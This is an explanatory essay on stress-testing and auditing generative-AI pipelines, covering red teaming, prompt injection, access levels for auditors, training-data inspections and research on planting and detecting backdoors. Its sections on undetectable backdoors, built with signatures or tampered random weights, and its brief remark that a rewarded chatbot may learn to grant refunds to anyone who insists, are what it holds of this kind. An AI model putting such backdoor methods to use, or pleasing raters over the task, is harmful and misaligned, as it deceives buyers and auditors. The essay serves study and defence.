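# Stress-Testing the Full Generative-AI Pipeline, from Data to Deployment

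## What the pipeline is and what testing all of it would mean

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video after learning patterns from a large body of existing material. Every such product depends on a chain of work that engineers call a pipeline. People collect data, engineers train a model on it, the model generates outputs for users, and a company deploys a product around the model and keeps changing it afterwards. Earlier work in the pipeline is *upstream*, and later work is *downstream*.

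Outsiders who test generative AI usually start with the finished model, typing in questions and reading the answers. Many researchers, auditors and campaigners consider this too narrow. They think nobody should call a system trustworthy until someone has tested every stage of its pipeline under hostile conditions.

### One chatbot, stage by stage

Suppose a furniture retailer wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about deliveries and refunds. It pays to use an AI developer's model rather than training its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work behind such a product into six stages, which often overlap and are sometimes carried out by different companies.

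Data collection and curation come first. The developer's staff and hired data workers gather huge numbers of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and convert the rest into a form that a model can learn from. Ideally the dataset comes with *provenance*, a verifiable record of where each part came from and how it was changed. Data gathered at this stage may contain private information or leave out some groups of people. An attacker may also publish pages designed to make a model trained on them behave as the attacker wants, which is called *data poisoning*. A poisoned model may have a *backdoor*, a behavior that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. If the data includes questions from a standard test, the model's score on that test will be too high.

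The next two stages are training. In pre-training, the developer runs the data through a neural network, a web of simple calculating units, while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between them (the *weights*) to reduce the network's mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on selected examples, rewards good answers and penalizes bad ones, often based on human ratings, and alternates between refining and testing until the model meets its specification. But the rewards are only a proxy for what the developer wants. If the raters favor agreeable answers, the retailer's chatbot may learn to grant a refund to anyone who insists.

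The retailer's own engineers become involved at system integration. In the Report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a *system* that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. To build the retailer's own smaller system, the engineers write standing instructions for the model, connect it to the order records and help pages, and add a filter that blocks harmful inputs and outputs. Each addition introduces faults that the developer is not responsible for. For example, a help page may give last year's refund period, or a customer may upload a document with hidden instructions that the model follows, an attack known as *prompt injection*.

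At deployment, customers start using the chatbot. The model generates a new answer to each question, and a fault from any earlier stage can reach them, for instance as a *hallucination*, a false statement presented as fact. The last stage, monitoring and updates, has no end date. The retailer reads complaints and edits its help pages, and the developer releases new versions of the model, perhaps at times that don't suit the retailer. Either kind of change can invalidate earlier test results. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

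So the customer depends on the whole chain, but the retailer sees only the last part of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outsiders know only a limited amount about how developers build, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, partly because companies protect trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company, such as the retailer, would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the upstream model.

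### A longer list of stages, and a complaint about red teaming

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) divides the pipeline into seven stages, from before any data exists to after the product is retired. For each stage, it describes what a skeptical reviewer should probe. The right-hand column applies this advice to the retailer.

| Stage | What reviewers should probe | On the retailer's chatbot |
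|---|---|---|
| Inception | Whether the problem needs AI at all, and what the system must never do | Would a clearer returns page do the job? |
| Design | Bad interactions between components, poor handling of errors and uncertainty, oversight that comes as an afterthought | When does the chatbot hand over to a person? |
| Data | Gaps, historical bias, poisoning, exposure of supposedly anonymous people, dependence on one outside source | Do the old chat logs include customers who write little English? |
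| Development | Compromised software libraries, faults in training, weak joints between the AI and older systems | Can a chat message alter the order database? |
| Deployment | Failed updates, heavy load, users who behave unlike testers | What do customers get if the model goes offline on a sale day? |
| Maintenance | Slow decline as the world changes, and alarms that staff ignore because so many are false | Who notices when answers about refunds get worse? |
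| Retirement | Leftover data in backups, and other work that relied on the system | Where do old transcripts with home addresses go? |

The six-stage list follows a general-purpose model from raw data to product. The seven-stage list fits any AI project, so the developer and the retailer each go through all seven stages. The retailer uses the developer's finished model as one input to its own development stage.

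Majumdar and colleagues list these stages to argue that AI companies have narrowed *red teaming*, which means having people or programs play the adversary to find flaws in a system or in the plans for it. They trace the practice to a Prussian war game of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, then through American Cold War simulations to computer security, where the National Security Agency took it up in the 1980s. Its purpose, as they see it, was to challenge assumptions while there was still time to change or abandon the plan. AI companies instead take a model they have already built and look for inputs that cause bad behavior. Majumdar and colleagues would keep that work, which they call micro-level, and add macro-level red teaming across all seven stages, with lawyers, managers and subject experts taking part alongside engineers. Teams would use discoveries about the model to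 re-examine the wider system, and use knowledge of the setting to guide tests of the model.

The paper proposes testing all seven stages but gives no example of a team that has done so. It also doesn't compare full-pipeline testing with ordinary model testing to show how many more faults the full version finds. It acknowledges that methods from computer security may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically, and that tracing a vulnerability from one component to another will require tools that don't exist yet.

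### Evaluation, stress test, red team, audit

People in the field use these words loosely. *Evaluation* is the broadest of them. Brundage and colleagues apply it to any activity that measures, characterizes or analyzes the properties of an AI system or of the organization that operates it. The retailer evaluates its chatbot by running 500 old customer questions through it and counting the correct answers. If 470 are correct, the score is 94 percent. The evaluation doesn't establish whether that score is good enough.

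A *stress test* evaluates a system under deliberately hostile, rare or extreme conditions to find where it fails. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes adversarial testing in much the same way, as trying to bring out failures of very low probability and high severity. Few of the 500 old questions will expose such failures, so testers have to write new ones. Google's developer guide, *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, recommends starting with a written policy on what the product must not do and a list of ways it could break that policy, then choosing test inputs that resemble the product's real uses. If the retailer's policy forbids legal advice, one test might have a furious customer ask whether to sue over a broken table.

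A red team receives a goal and decides how to pursue it. If the goal is a refund for a sofa that nobody bought, the team might argue with the chatbot, hide instructions in an image of a receipt, or discover that a tired employee approves whatever the chatbot recommends. No set of prepared questions would reveal the employee's habit. The kind of red team that Majumdar and colleagues want would also have met months earlier to ask why the chatbot needed any say over refunds. They do not propose red teaming as a replacement for the 500 questions, and they cite CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, which treats AI red teaming as one subset of testing and evaluation.

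An *audit* examines a system or an organization against stated claims or standards and ends in a reported conclusion. The engineering standard that Raji and colleagues quote calls for an independent evaluation of whether software products and processes conform to the applicable rules, plans and specifications. Say the retailer promises that its chatbot never reveals one customer's orders to another. An auditor works out what evidence would support that promise. She reads the access logs, repeats some of the stress tests, interviews the engineers and writes a report. She also uses the retailer's own scores and red-team findings as evidence. Usage of the term varies, though. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines AI audits as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific desiderata, and by that definition a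 careful evaluation with clear criteria is already an audit.

### What an auditor gets to see

With *black-box access* an auditor can send inputs and read outputs, as any of the retailer's customers can. *Grey-box access* adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities from which it picks its next words. With *white-box access* the auditor can examine the model's weights and internal activity, compute gradients, and train the model further. Gradients measure how small changes would alter the output, so an algorithm can use them to search for inputs that break the model, where a person would have to guess. Further training can bring out harmful abilities that normally lie dormant. *Outside-the-box access*, a term that Casper and colleagues introduced, covers information about how the system was developed and how the company uses it, including training data, code, documentation,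 deployment details, and the developer's own test results.

In the table where Casper and colleagues match techniques to access, white-box access permits every kind of attack on the model but no examination of the data. An auditor with outside-the-box access can examine data and methods, but can't attack the model with that access alone. Neither kind of access includes the other, so testing every stage requires both. Casper and colleagues argue that outside-the-box access lets an auditor trace a problem back to a dataset or to a decision by the developer.

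Authors also define white-box access differently. Brundage and colleagues include training data in it, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes it as typically leaving the data out. An auditor said to have had "white-box access" may or may not have looked at the training data.

In the running example, the retailer has black-box access to the model and outside-the-box access to everything it added. It can give an auditor its help pages and logs. Only the developer could supply the rest. The evidence Brundage and colleagues list for audits of leading developers includes saved snapshots of the model from different points in training, records of computing use, board minutes and staff interviews. It also includes versions of the model with few safeguards, since a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

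### Two meanings of "end-to-end"

End-to-end testing can mean *stage coverage*, in which every stage is tested, or *fault propagation*, in which a tester introduces a fault at one stage and measures its effect at a later one.

Tests can cover every stage of the chatbot's pipeline without showing how errors propagate from one stage to the next. Suppose one team samples the training data and finds it clean, another scores the model, and a third attacks the finished product. The sample may have missed two hundred bogus pages about consumers' rights, and nobody has traced whether a bad page leads to a bad answer. To measure the effect of such pages, the developer would have to plant some in the training data, train a model on it, and count how often the chatbot repeats them. The retailer can't do that, but it can run the same kind of experiment on its own part of the system. In a test copy, its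 engineers change the refund period on one help page from 30 days to 300. Then they check whether the chatbot repeats the error, whether the filter catches it, and how long the monitoring takes to raise an alarm.

Passing tests on each stage separately gives only weak information about such effects. Raji and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that machine-learning models mix their data sources together, so changing anything changes everything. They add that a choice of dataset or model design can be right in its own context and still cause problems when it interacts with other choices. Majumdar and colleagues note that corrupted data or an interrupted training run can weaken a model in subtle ways that become apparent only after failures. Brundage and colleagues call judging the whole from one part an *abstraction error*. Propagation tests are also narrow, because each follows one fault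 along one path and a pipeline has a great many possible faults and paths.

### From internal audits to data workers

Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, published a detailed end-to-end framework almost three years before ChatGPT came out. They wrote it for a company's own audit staff, on the grounds that outside auditors could query a model but had no access to its training data or intermediate versions. The framework has five steps, whose initials give it the name SMACTR:

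- Scoping: the auditors review what the product is for, which principles should govern it and whom it could harm.
- Mapping: they record who built what, interview the people involved and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that works through a design's foreseeable failures.
- Artifact collection: they gather the documents, including a datasheet for the training data and a "model card" on the model's performance and intended uses.
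- Testing: they probe the system with adversarial inputs and rate each risk by likelihood and severity.
- Reflection: they compare the results with the company's declared principles, agree on a plan of repairs with the engineers and file a record from which others can reconstruct the main decisions.

Two hypothetical clients illustrate this. One wants a smile detector for photo booths. The documents show that 77.8 percent of the faces in the dataset belong to people aged 45 or under, and that the dataset has other imbalances. In testing, the model performs unevenly across groups of users, and the audit may end with a new model trained on more varied faces. The other client wants a tool to screen for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could leave a child dead, so the company may stall or cancel the project.

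This is stage coverage. The auditors trace a bad result back to a likely cause in the data, but nobody plants a fault to confirm the link. Both clients are fictional, so the paper explains how such an audit would run but does not show how many faults it would catch. It acknowledges another weakness, that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine.

AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy organization, defines the pipeline much more broadly. In *Why we need to audit algorithms and AI from end to end*, Marsh follows it from the decision about a tool's purpose to the business model around it and the changes after launch. His upstream example is the work of making models less toxic. Citing press reports, he describes workers in Kenya who labeled extreme material, including sexual violence, for $1.30 to $2 an hour at Sama, a contractor for companies including OpenAI and Meta. Some had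 answered advertisements for call-center jobs. He also counts the energy and water that training consumes. His downstream example is the use of generative tools to make degrading sexual images of real women and girls, including politicians and schoolgirls. The labeling that harmed the workers also makes such images harder to produce, and an auditor who examined only one end of the pipeline would miss this tradeoff.

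Finding underpaid workers takes contracts, pay records and interviews, which a stress test cannot replace. Marsh therefore wants labor organizations and women's groups involved, and he expects supply-chain law to address some of these harms better than the European Union's AI Act does. He rejects scrutinizing AI at only one level, whether by making models explainable or by red teaming in laboratories. By his account, a chatbot that never gave a wrong answer could still fail an end-to-end audit. AlgorithmWatch was still exploring how to investigate both cases when he wrote, so the article sets out a program but reports no completed audit.

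### Necessary, sufficient, feasible

A system is trustworthy, in the sense used here, when evidence justifies people's trust in it, regardless of how confident they feel. The claim that justified trust requires testing the whole pipeline raises three questions, each of which needs its own answer.

Brundage and colleagues compare testing every stage of the pipeline to food safety checks. Dairy farmers test raw milk, factories test it again on arrival, and government inspectors take random samples along the supply chain, so contamination that gets past one check will probably face another. The analogy supports having several checks, but it doesn't establish that milk becomes untrustworthy when one is missing. A skeptic can reply that a strong enough test of the finished product makes the earlier ones redundant. Whether every stage needs testing therefore depends largely on whether a test that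 strong can exist for a generative model.

Even if the developer and the retailer test everything and find nothing wrong, the system may still fail after deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-deployment results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. Components that pass their tests separately can still fail when combined, and the help pages will change next month. Majumdar and colleagues set out seven stages but accept that no amount of testing before launch can anticipate every problem.

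Whether anyone can test the whole pipeline today depends on access, money and method. The retailer cannot inspect the training data, and although the developer can, no staff could read all of it. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four "assurance levels" and judge the top two to be technically and organizationally infeasible for now. The highest level would rule out serious deception by the company. If testing every stage is both necessary and infeasible, nobody yet has grounds to call any such system trustworthy, however well it has done on the tests people can run.

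## What theory says a test of the finished model can prove

Theorists give four reasons to doubt that any test of the finished model can replace tests of the earlier stages. Random tests miss rare failures, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from any efficient test, models with equal scores can behave differently, and sound components can make an unsound system. Each argument has its own assumptions, and not all four arguments favor testing the earlier stages.

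### What ten thousand clean tests rule out

Suppose the retailer's engineers pick *n* customer questions at random, put them to the chatbot and find no failures. Call the chatbot's true failure rate *p*. One question passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent questions all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

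(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and the bound is about 3/*n*.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03 percent. At that rate, a chatbot that answers a million questions a day would fail 300 times a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. To rule out more than one failure a day with the same confidence, the engineers would need three million tests without a failure, and someone would have to recognize any wrong answer.

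The formula also assumes that the questions are independent and come from the same mix that customers ask. Say the engineers write 100 questions and reword each one 100 times, which gives 10,000 tests. If all the rewordings of a question pass or fail together, *n* is effectively 100 and the bound is about 3 percent.

Tests that resemble customers' normal use can miss behavior that an attacker triggers deliberately. Suppose a backdoor opens when the input contains one particular string of 12 lowercase letters. There are about 95 quadrillion such strings, so 10,000 random ones have roughly a one in ten trillion chance of including it. An attacker who knows the string succeeds every time. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem for a bank that buys a loan-approval model, where random spot-checks will miss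 bad behavior on inputs that are rare in normal use.

The best objection is that testers needn't sample at random either. A red team looks for failures on purpose, using gradients if it has white-box access, and one success proves a fault that random questions might never have reached. But a search that finds nothing gives no equivalent of the 3/*n* bound. It shows only that the team's methods didn't find a fault, and the value of that result depends on whether they could have found it. For some faults, cryptographers can prove that no efficient method would find them.

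### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine that the bank hires a fictional company, Snoogle, to train its loan model. Snoogle returns a highly accurate model but keeps a secret key. The key lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. Snoogle could sell this service to applicants.

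The construction uses digital signatures. Whoever holds a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. Snoogle trains a model honestly, then adds a signature checker that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. An ordinary application contains no valid signature, so the system returns the model's answer. If Snoogle has hidden a valid signature in the application's small details, the checker overrides the model and returns whatever answer Snoogle wants.

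The theorem is that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient tester with black-box access can distinguish from the honest version. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but digital signatures depend on them. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Such a tester can't find even one input on which the honest and backdoored models disagree, so every accuracy test gives them practically the same score. Seeing many doctored applications doesn't help anyone make a new one either.

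An auditor who opened this model might notice the signature checker, because the construction doesn't hide it. A second theorem shows that, for one special kind of network, a backdoor can be hard to find even by inspecting the model. In the *random Fourier features* method, the trainer draws the first layer of weights at random, keeps them fixed, and trains only the final layer. A dishonest trainer instead draws them from a distribution with a faint regularity along a secret direction. Adding that direction to an input reverses the network's decision. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use the same problems to design encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

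Even an auditor with the weights and all the training data could not detect the backdoor, because the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampered only with the random numbers. Checking where those numbers came from would expose the fraud, which no efficient test of the finished network would do. This is the strongest theoretical case for examining an upstream stage. However, anyone who sees both a doctored input and its original can recover the backdoor's key by subtracting one from the other.

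The theorems apply less directly to an ordinary chatbot because they cover classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. The second theorem covers only networks with a single hidden layer whose random weights never change. A language model's weights also start out random, but training adjusts them repeatedly. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor of this kind can survive such adjustment. They also prove that a trainer can rebuild any network so that further gradient training leaves it unchanged, so a buyer can't count on extra training to remove a backdoor.

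*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the result by assuming that honest companies scramble their models before release to protect trade secrets and private data, so a scrambled model arouses no suspicion. The scrambling method, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, preserves what a program does but makes its code very hard to understand. Under that assumption, if both this method and one-way functions exist, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in any neural network from an auditor who has all the weights. The extension to language models also needs a *steganographic function*, which conceals a message inside ordinary-looking text. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical.

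In all of these proofs, the saboteur is the trainer. The retailer may worry more about an outsider who plants bogus pages for the developer to collect, and a theorem about that attack favors the defender. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers whose secret rule for triggering the backdoor reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. If 10,000 labeled examples are enough to teach the model the rule, a defender with as many examples can learn it by running the same training procedure. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, the model can't learn it either, so the attack fails.

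Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, the backdoor opened when the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, it opened when a secretly weighted sum of all 16 numbers left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. With 10,000 trigger examples of the easy rule, the attacker's models classified new inputs with 86 to 94 percent accuracy and the defender's with 85 to 93 percent. Under the hard rule, both stayed at about 50 percent, the same as guessing. The attacker's models had memorized most of their training examples but learned no rule that worked on new ones.

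This result concerns only reconstructing a rule from labeled examples of the trigger, which a tester who doesn't suspect a backdoor won't have. Kaneko also tried a defender who had the weights but no examples. This defender used an existing tool, Piccolo, to search the backdoored model for likely triggers and took the labels from the model's own responses. For a backdoor that needed one or two particular strings in the input, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. The theorem doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the randomness or optimize their poisoned inputs against the secret rule.

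Detectors for language models have also done well against the backdoors that researchers usually plant. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports near-perfect separation of triggering inputs from harmless ones in fine-tuned language models, including one designed to evade detectors of internal activity. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) presents UNMASK, a detector for models that generate text by filling in masked words. UNMASK caught 99.3 percent of cases on average across 40 poisoned settings, with a 5 percent false alarm rate, while the best defense borrowed from other kinds of model caught 54.8 percent. These results don't contradict the theorems, because none of the backdoors in these experiments were built on cryptographic principles.

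A defender might also remove a backdoor without finding it. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed averaging a model's answers over slightly altered copies of each input, but this works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's own alterations are. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach, which it compares to washing one's hands to remove germs that nobody can see. Its example is a program that adds numbers but is wrong on 15 percent of inputs. To find *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and has it add the two answers, which cancels out the *u*. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. An attacker who corrupted the answer to *x* + *y* gains almost nothing, because the program hardly ever receives that question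 directly.

The same technique can clean a model if the true function it approximates has a simple enough structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for functions close to linear functions, to polynomials and to one family of functions with yes-or-no inputs. In the linear case, their method needs no training data or access to the weights. They call these results preliminary evidence and leave open whether the method extends to structures common in real data. Replying well to an angry customer, for example, is far from a linear function. But where the method does apply, people can use a model safely even if nobody can detect its backdoor.

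### The same score from different models

A pipeline can also produce an unreliable model without any attacker. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a pipeline *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Held-out data comes from the same source as the training data, but the developer sets it aside for testing.

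They illustrate the problem with a standard model of epidemics. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate of transmission and *D* is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Forecasters can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β or *D* separately. If infections grow at 0.2 a day, a β of 0.4 with a *D* of 5 days fits the early counts exactly as well as a β of 0.25 with a *D* of 20 days. Yet the model predicts that about 15 percent of the population will be infected at once at the peak in the first case, and about 48 percent in the second.

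D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in neural networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the same images with the same code. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. On the ordinary test, they averaged 75.9 percent accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, they averaged 19.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated images.

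They found something similar in BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters. They pre-trained it five times, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0 and 96.5 percent. They also measured how strongly each model's choices followed the real proportion of women in an occupation, even where the sentence itself settled the answer. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models from the same pre-training run tended to resemble one another, so the arbitrary choice of pre-training seed still affected the model's use of stereotypes after fine-tuning.

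The argument assumes that such differences are real and not due to chance in small test sets, which was not always clear. Among ten skin-condition classifiers, accuracy on two of the skin types varied more than overall accuracy did. Chance could easily explain the extra variation for one skin type, but probably not for the other.

However, D'Amour and colleagues discovered these differences by stress-testing finished models. Inspecting the data or the code would not have revealed them, because the 50 image classifiers shared both. Underspecification is therefore a reason to test outputs more thoroughly and to doubt that upstream checks could replace those tests.

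Testers still have to know what to look for, as the original argument held. Performance on one kind of damaged image was a poor predictor of performance on another, so passing five stress tests gives weak assurance about a sixth that nobody has written. D'Amour and colleagues also conclude that a stress-test result applies to one trained model, not to the method that produced it. If the developer retrains the retailer's model, even with the same data and code, the old results don't carry over. Their experiments covered classifiers, other prediction tools and BERT, but did not measure how large the effect is in a modern chatbot.

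### Sound parts and an unsound whole

Even a thoroughly tested model is only one component of the retailer's chatbot. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, give a hypothetical example of a company that offers its staff a chatbot for mental health support. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the combined messages as a crisis. The language model then receives a crisis plan and writes a therapeutic reply to match. The system files a formal report about a passing complaint, even though each component responded sensibly to what it received.

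Neumann and Singh call this kind of accumulation a *cascade*. In a comparison they borrow, a cook can remove an ingredient from a salad, but nobody can tell which ingredient in a blended soup tastes wrong or whether the combination is at fault.

Testing the parts separately can miss unfairness in the combined system. Suppose the retailer uses two automatic screens for refund claims, and a customer must pass both. Tested alone, each screen approves half of the honest claims from native English speakers and half of those from other customers, so each looks fair. But among native speakers, the two screens approve the same people, so 500 of every 1,000 honest claimants get a refund. Among other customers, the two decisions are independent, so only 250 of every 1,000 do.

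Neumann and Singh accept that testing the assembled product arguably bypasses the problem of the chain, but they object that an auditor who sees only the outcome can't explain how it came about. That explanation matters when someone has to repair the system or take responsibility. It matters less to a retailer deciding whether to launch, because a test of the whole refund process would have revealed 500 approvals against 250. The composition argument is therefore strong against testing components separately and against relying on the developer's tests of the bare model, but weaker against a good test of the complete product.

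Such a test can still miss behavior, because some components run only after certain inputs and an AI agent may choose its tools while it works. An agent that can call any of ten tools at each of four steps has 10,000 possible sequences, and a test covers only the ones its questions trigger.

### Four stages and four tests

The protection that upstream tests add depends on where faults are visible. The table gives the share of faults that escape detection in a simplified pipeline with four stages, each with one test that catches 80 percent of the faults visible at that stage.

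| Where each fault is visible | All four tests | Only the last test |
|---|---|---|
| At all four stages | 0.16% | 20% |
| Only at the stage where it arose, with faults spread evenly | 20% | 80% |

If a fault is visible at every stage and the tests miss it independently, it escapes with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16 percent. If it is visible at only one stage, only one test can catch it, and 20 percent of such faults escape even when all four tests run. If the company runs only the last test and each fault is visible only where it arose, that test cannot catch the three quarters of faults that arose at earlier stages. It also misses a fifth of the rest, another 5 percent of the total, so 80 percent escape.

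The 0.16 percent figure depends heavily on the four tests missing faults independently. If they all miss the same faults, 20 percent escape and the three extra tests add nothing. That could happen if one team wrote every test from the same list of possible faults. A single final test would also do as well as all four together if every fault were visible to it and it caught 99.84 percent of them.

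The faults in the four arguments appear at different stages. Tampered random numbers are visible during training, but in the networks the theorem covers, they can't be detected afterward. A weakness on pixelated images appears only once the model exists, and the gap in refunds appears only in the assembled product. A company that tested only its data and code would miss both of these. If it tested only its product, it would miss the tampering, and it could also miss the weakness on pixelated images if nobody thought to try one.

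None of this shows how common such faults are. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor, but we can't estimate from a proof how many trainers have done so, and efficient testing would by definition miss the backdoors that were planted successfully. D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in every deep-learning pipeline they examined, but they chose those pipelines themselves. Neumann and Singh describe how a cascade could happen but don't count any. The table's 80 percent catch rate and even spread of faults are invented for the arithmetic, and real values would have to come from examining actual data, models and failures.

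## Inspections of real training data

Some large datasets are public, so researchers can look for real faults in them instead of assuming a fault rate. They have found illegal images, passports and credit cards in datasets that people had already downloaded or used for training. Inspections work best when researchers can describe in advance what they are looking for, and much worse when an attacker has disguised the content. If a company keeps its data secret, outsiders can only guess at what it contains from the model.

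### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of more than 5.85 billion links to web images, each with a caption. The nonprofit LAION compiled it from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, and developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Thiel (2023), of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the dataset included many hundreds of known instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

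Informal searches had missed the child sexual abuse material. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, had written that people had spent a lot of time looking for such material and found none. Thiel's first sample, which came from an outside tip, also produced no matches.

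American law forbids most researchers to view these images, so the team had to find them without looking. It relied on *hashes*, short fingerprints that a program computes from a file. An exact hash changes completely if anything in the image changes. A perceptual hash stays much the same after resizing or recompression. Child-protection organizations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images. Thiel described the rest of the method in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

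1. The team took links that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be explicit and sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares perceptual hashes with those of known images.
2. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may lawfully view the material, checked the matches.
3. The team searched the dataset for entries similar to the confirmed ones, using the numbers that represent each image's content, and sent these to PhotoDNA too. In one segment, as MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reported, 27 matches led to 2,773 results.
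4. A classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organization, scored images that PhotoDNA had not recognized, and the Canadian centre received the highest-scoring ones.
5. The team compared exact hashes stored with the dataset against a list from the American National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

The team found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts validated 1,008. PhotoDNA accepted five queries a second by default. At that rate, scanning the whole dataset would have taken about 37 years, so the team never ran most entries through it. The hash lists also omit new images. About 30 percent of the links the team checked were dead, although developers may have downloaded those images while the links still worked. In his report, Thiel calls the count a significant undercount. His "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times as high.

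LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version eight months later. It had computed exact hashes of the images in early 2023, so it could check even those whose links had since died. LAION (2024) compared these hashes with 16.2 million from two child-protection organizations, plus others from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links. It calls this number an upper bound that refutes larger estimates. However, the bound applies only to exact copies of listed images, because exact hashes miss cropped or recompressed copies and the lists don't contain images that the organizations haven't seen.

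Removing illegal links from a public dataset can expose them, because anyone can compare the old and new versions to get a list of what was removed. LAION therefore removed about 65 million entries in all, most of them flagged by broader filters, so that the few illegal ones are hard to pick out.

The new version doesn't change models that developers have already trained. Thiel recommended withdrawing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures, and estimated that people had built thousands of models from it. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) noted that Runway, which had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, later removed it from Hugging Face. Thiel wrote that the illegal images probably had some influence on the model's output, but that their number did not show that the influence was drastic. Measuring the effect would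 require training models with and without the images.

### Personal data in CommonPool

CommonPool followed LAION-5B in 2023. It contains 12.8 billion image links with captions, drawn from Common Crawl's snapshots of 2014 to 2022. Its curators warned that it very probably contained sensitive data and supplied software that blurs faces by default. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) tested how much personal information remained.

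The researchers downloaded a random 0.1 percent of the dataset, or 12.8 million entries. One program read any text inside the images, and Presidio, a Microsoft tool, flagged names, card numbers and other identifying details. Presidio often flags random strings of digits as account numbers, so the researchers inspected flagged items by hand and counted only those they could confirm. They found credit cards with security codes, driver's licenses, passports and Social Security numbers. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption.

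The researchers had to do much of the work of counting resumes by hand. A keyword search produced 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. After the researchers discarded everything illegible, obviously fake or not a resume, 805 remained. They then looked for each person online and matched 168 of the resumes, accepting a match only if a public profile or news article shared at least three details with the resume, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year.

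Since the sample was one thousandth of the dataset, 168 resumes suggest about 168,000 in the whole. Chance variation in such a count is roughly its square root, here 13, which gives an ordinary 95 percent interval of about 143,000 to 193,000. Hong and colleagues widened theirs to 136,000 to 200,000 because they made several estimates from the same sample. The estimate covers only resumes that their method could find, which leaves out people without a public profile and many documents in languages other than English.

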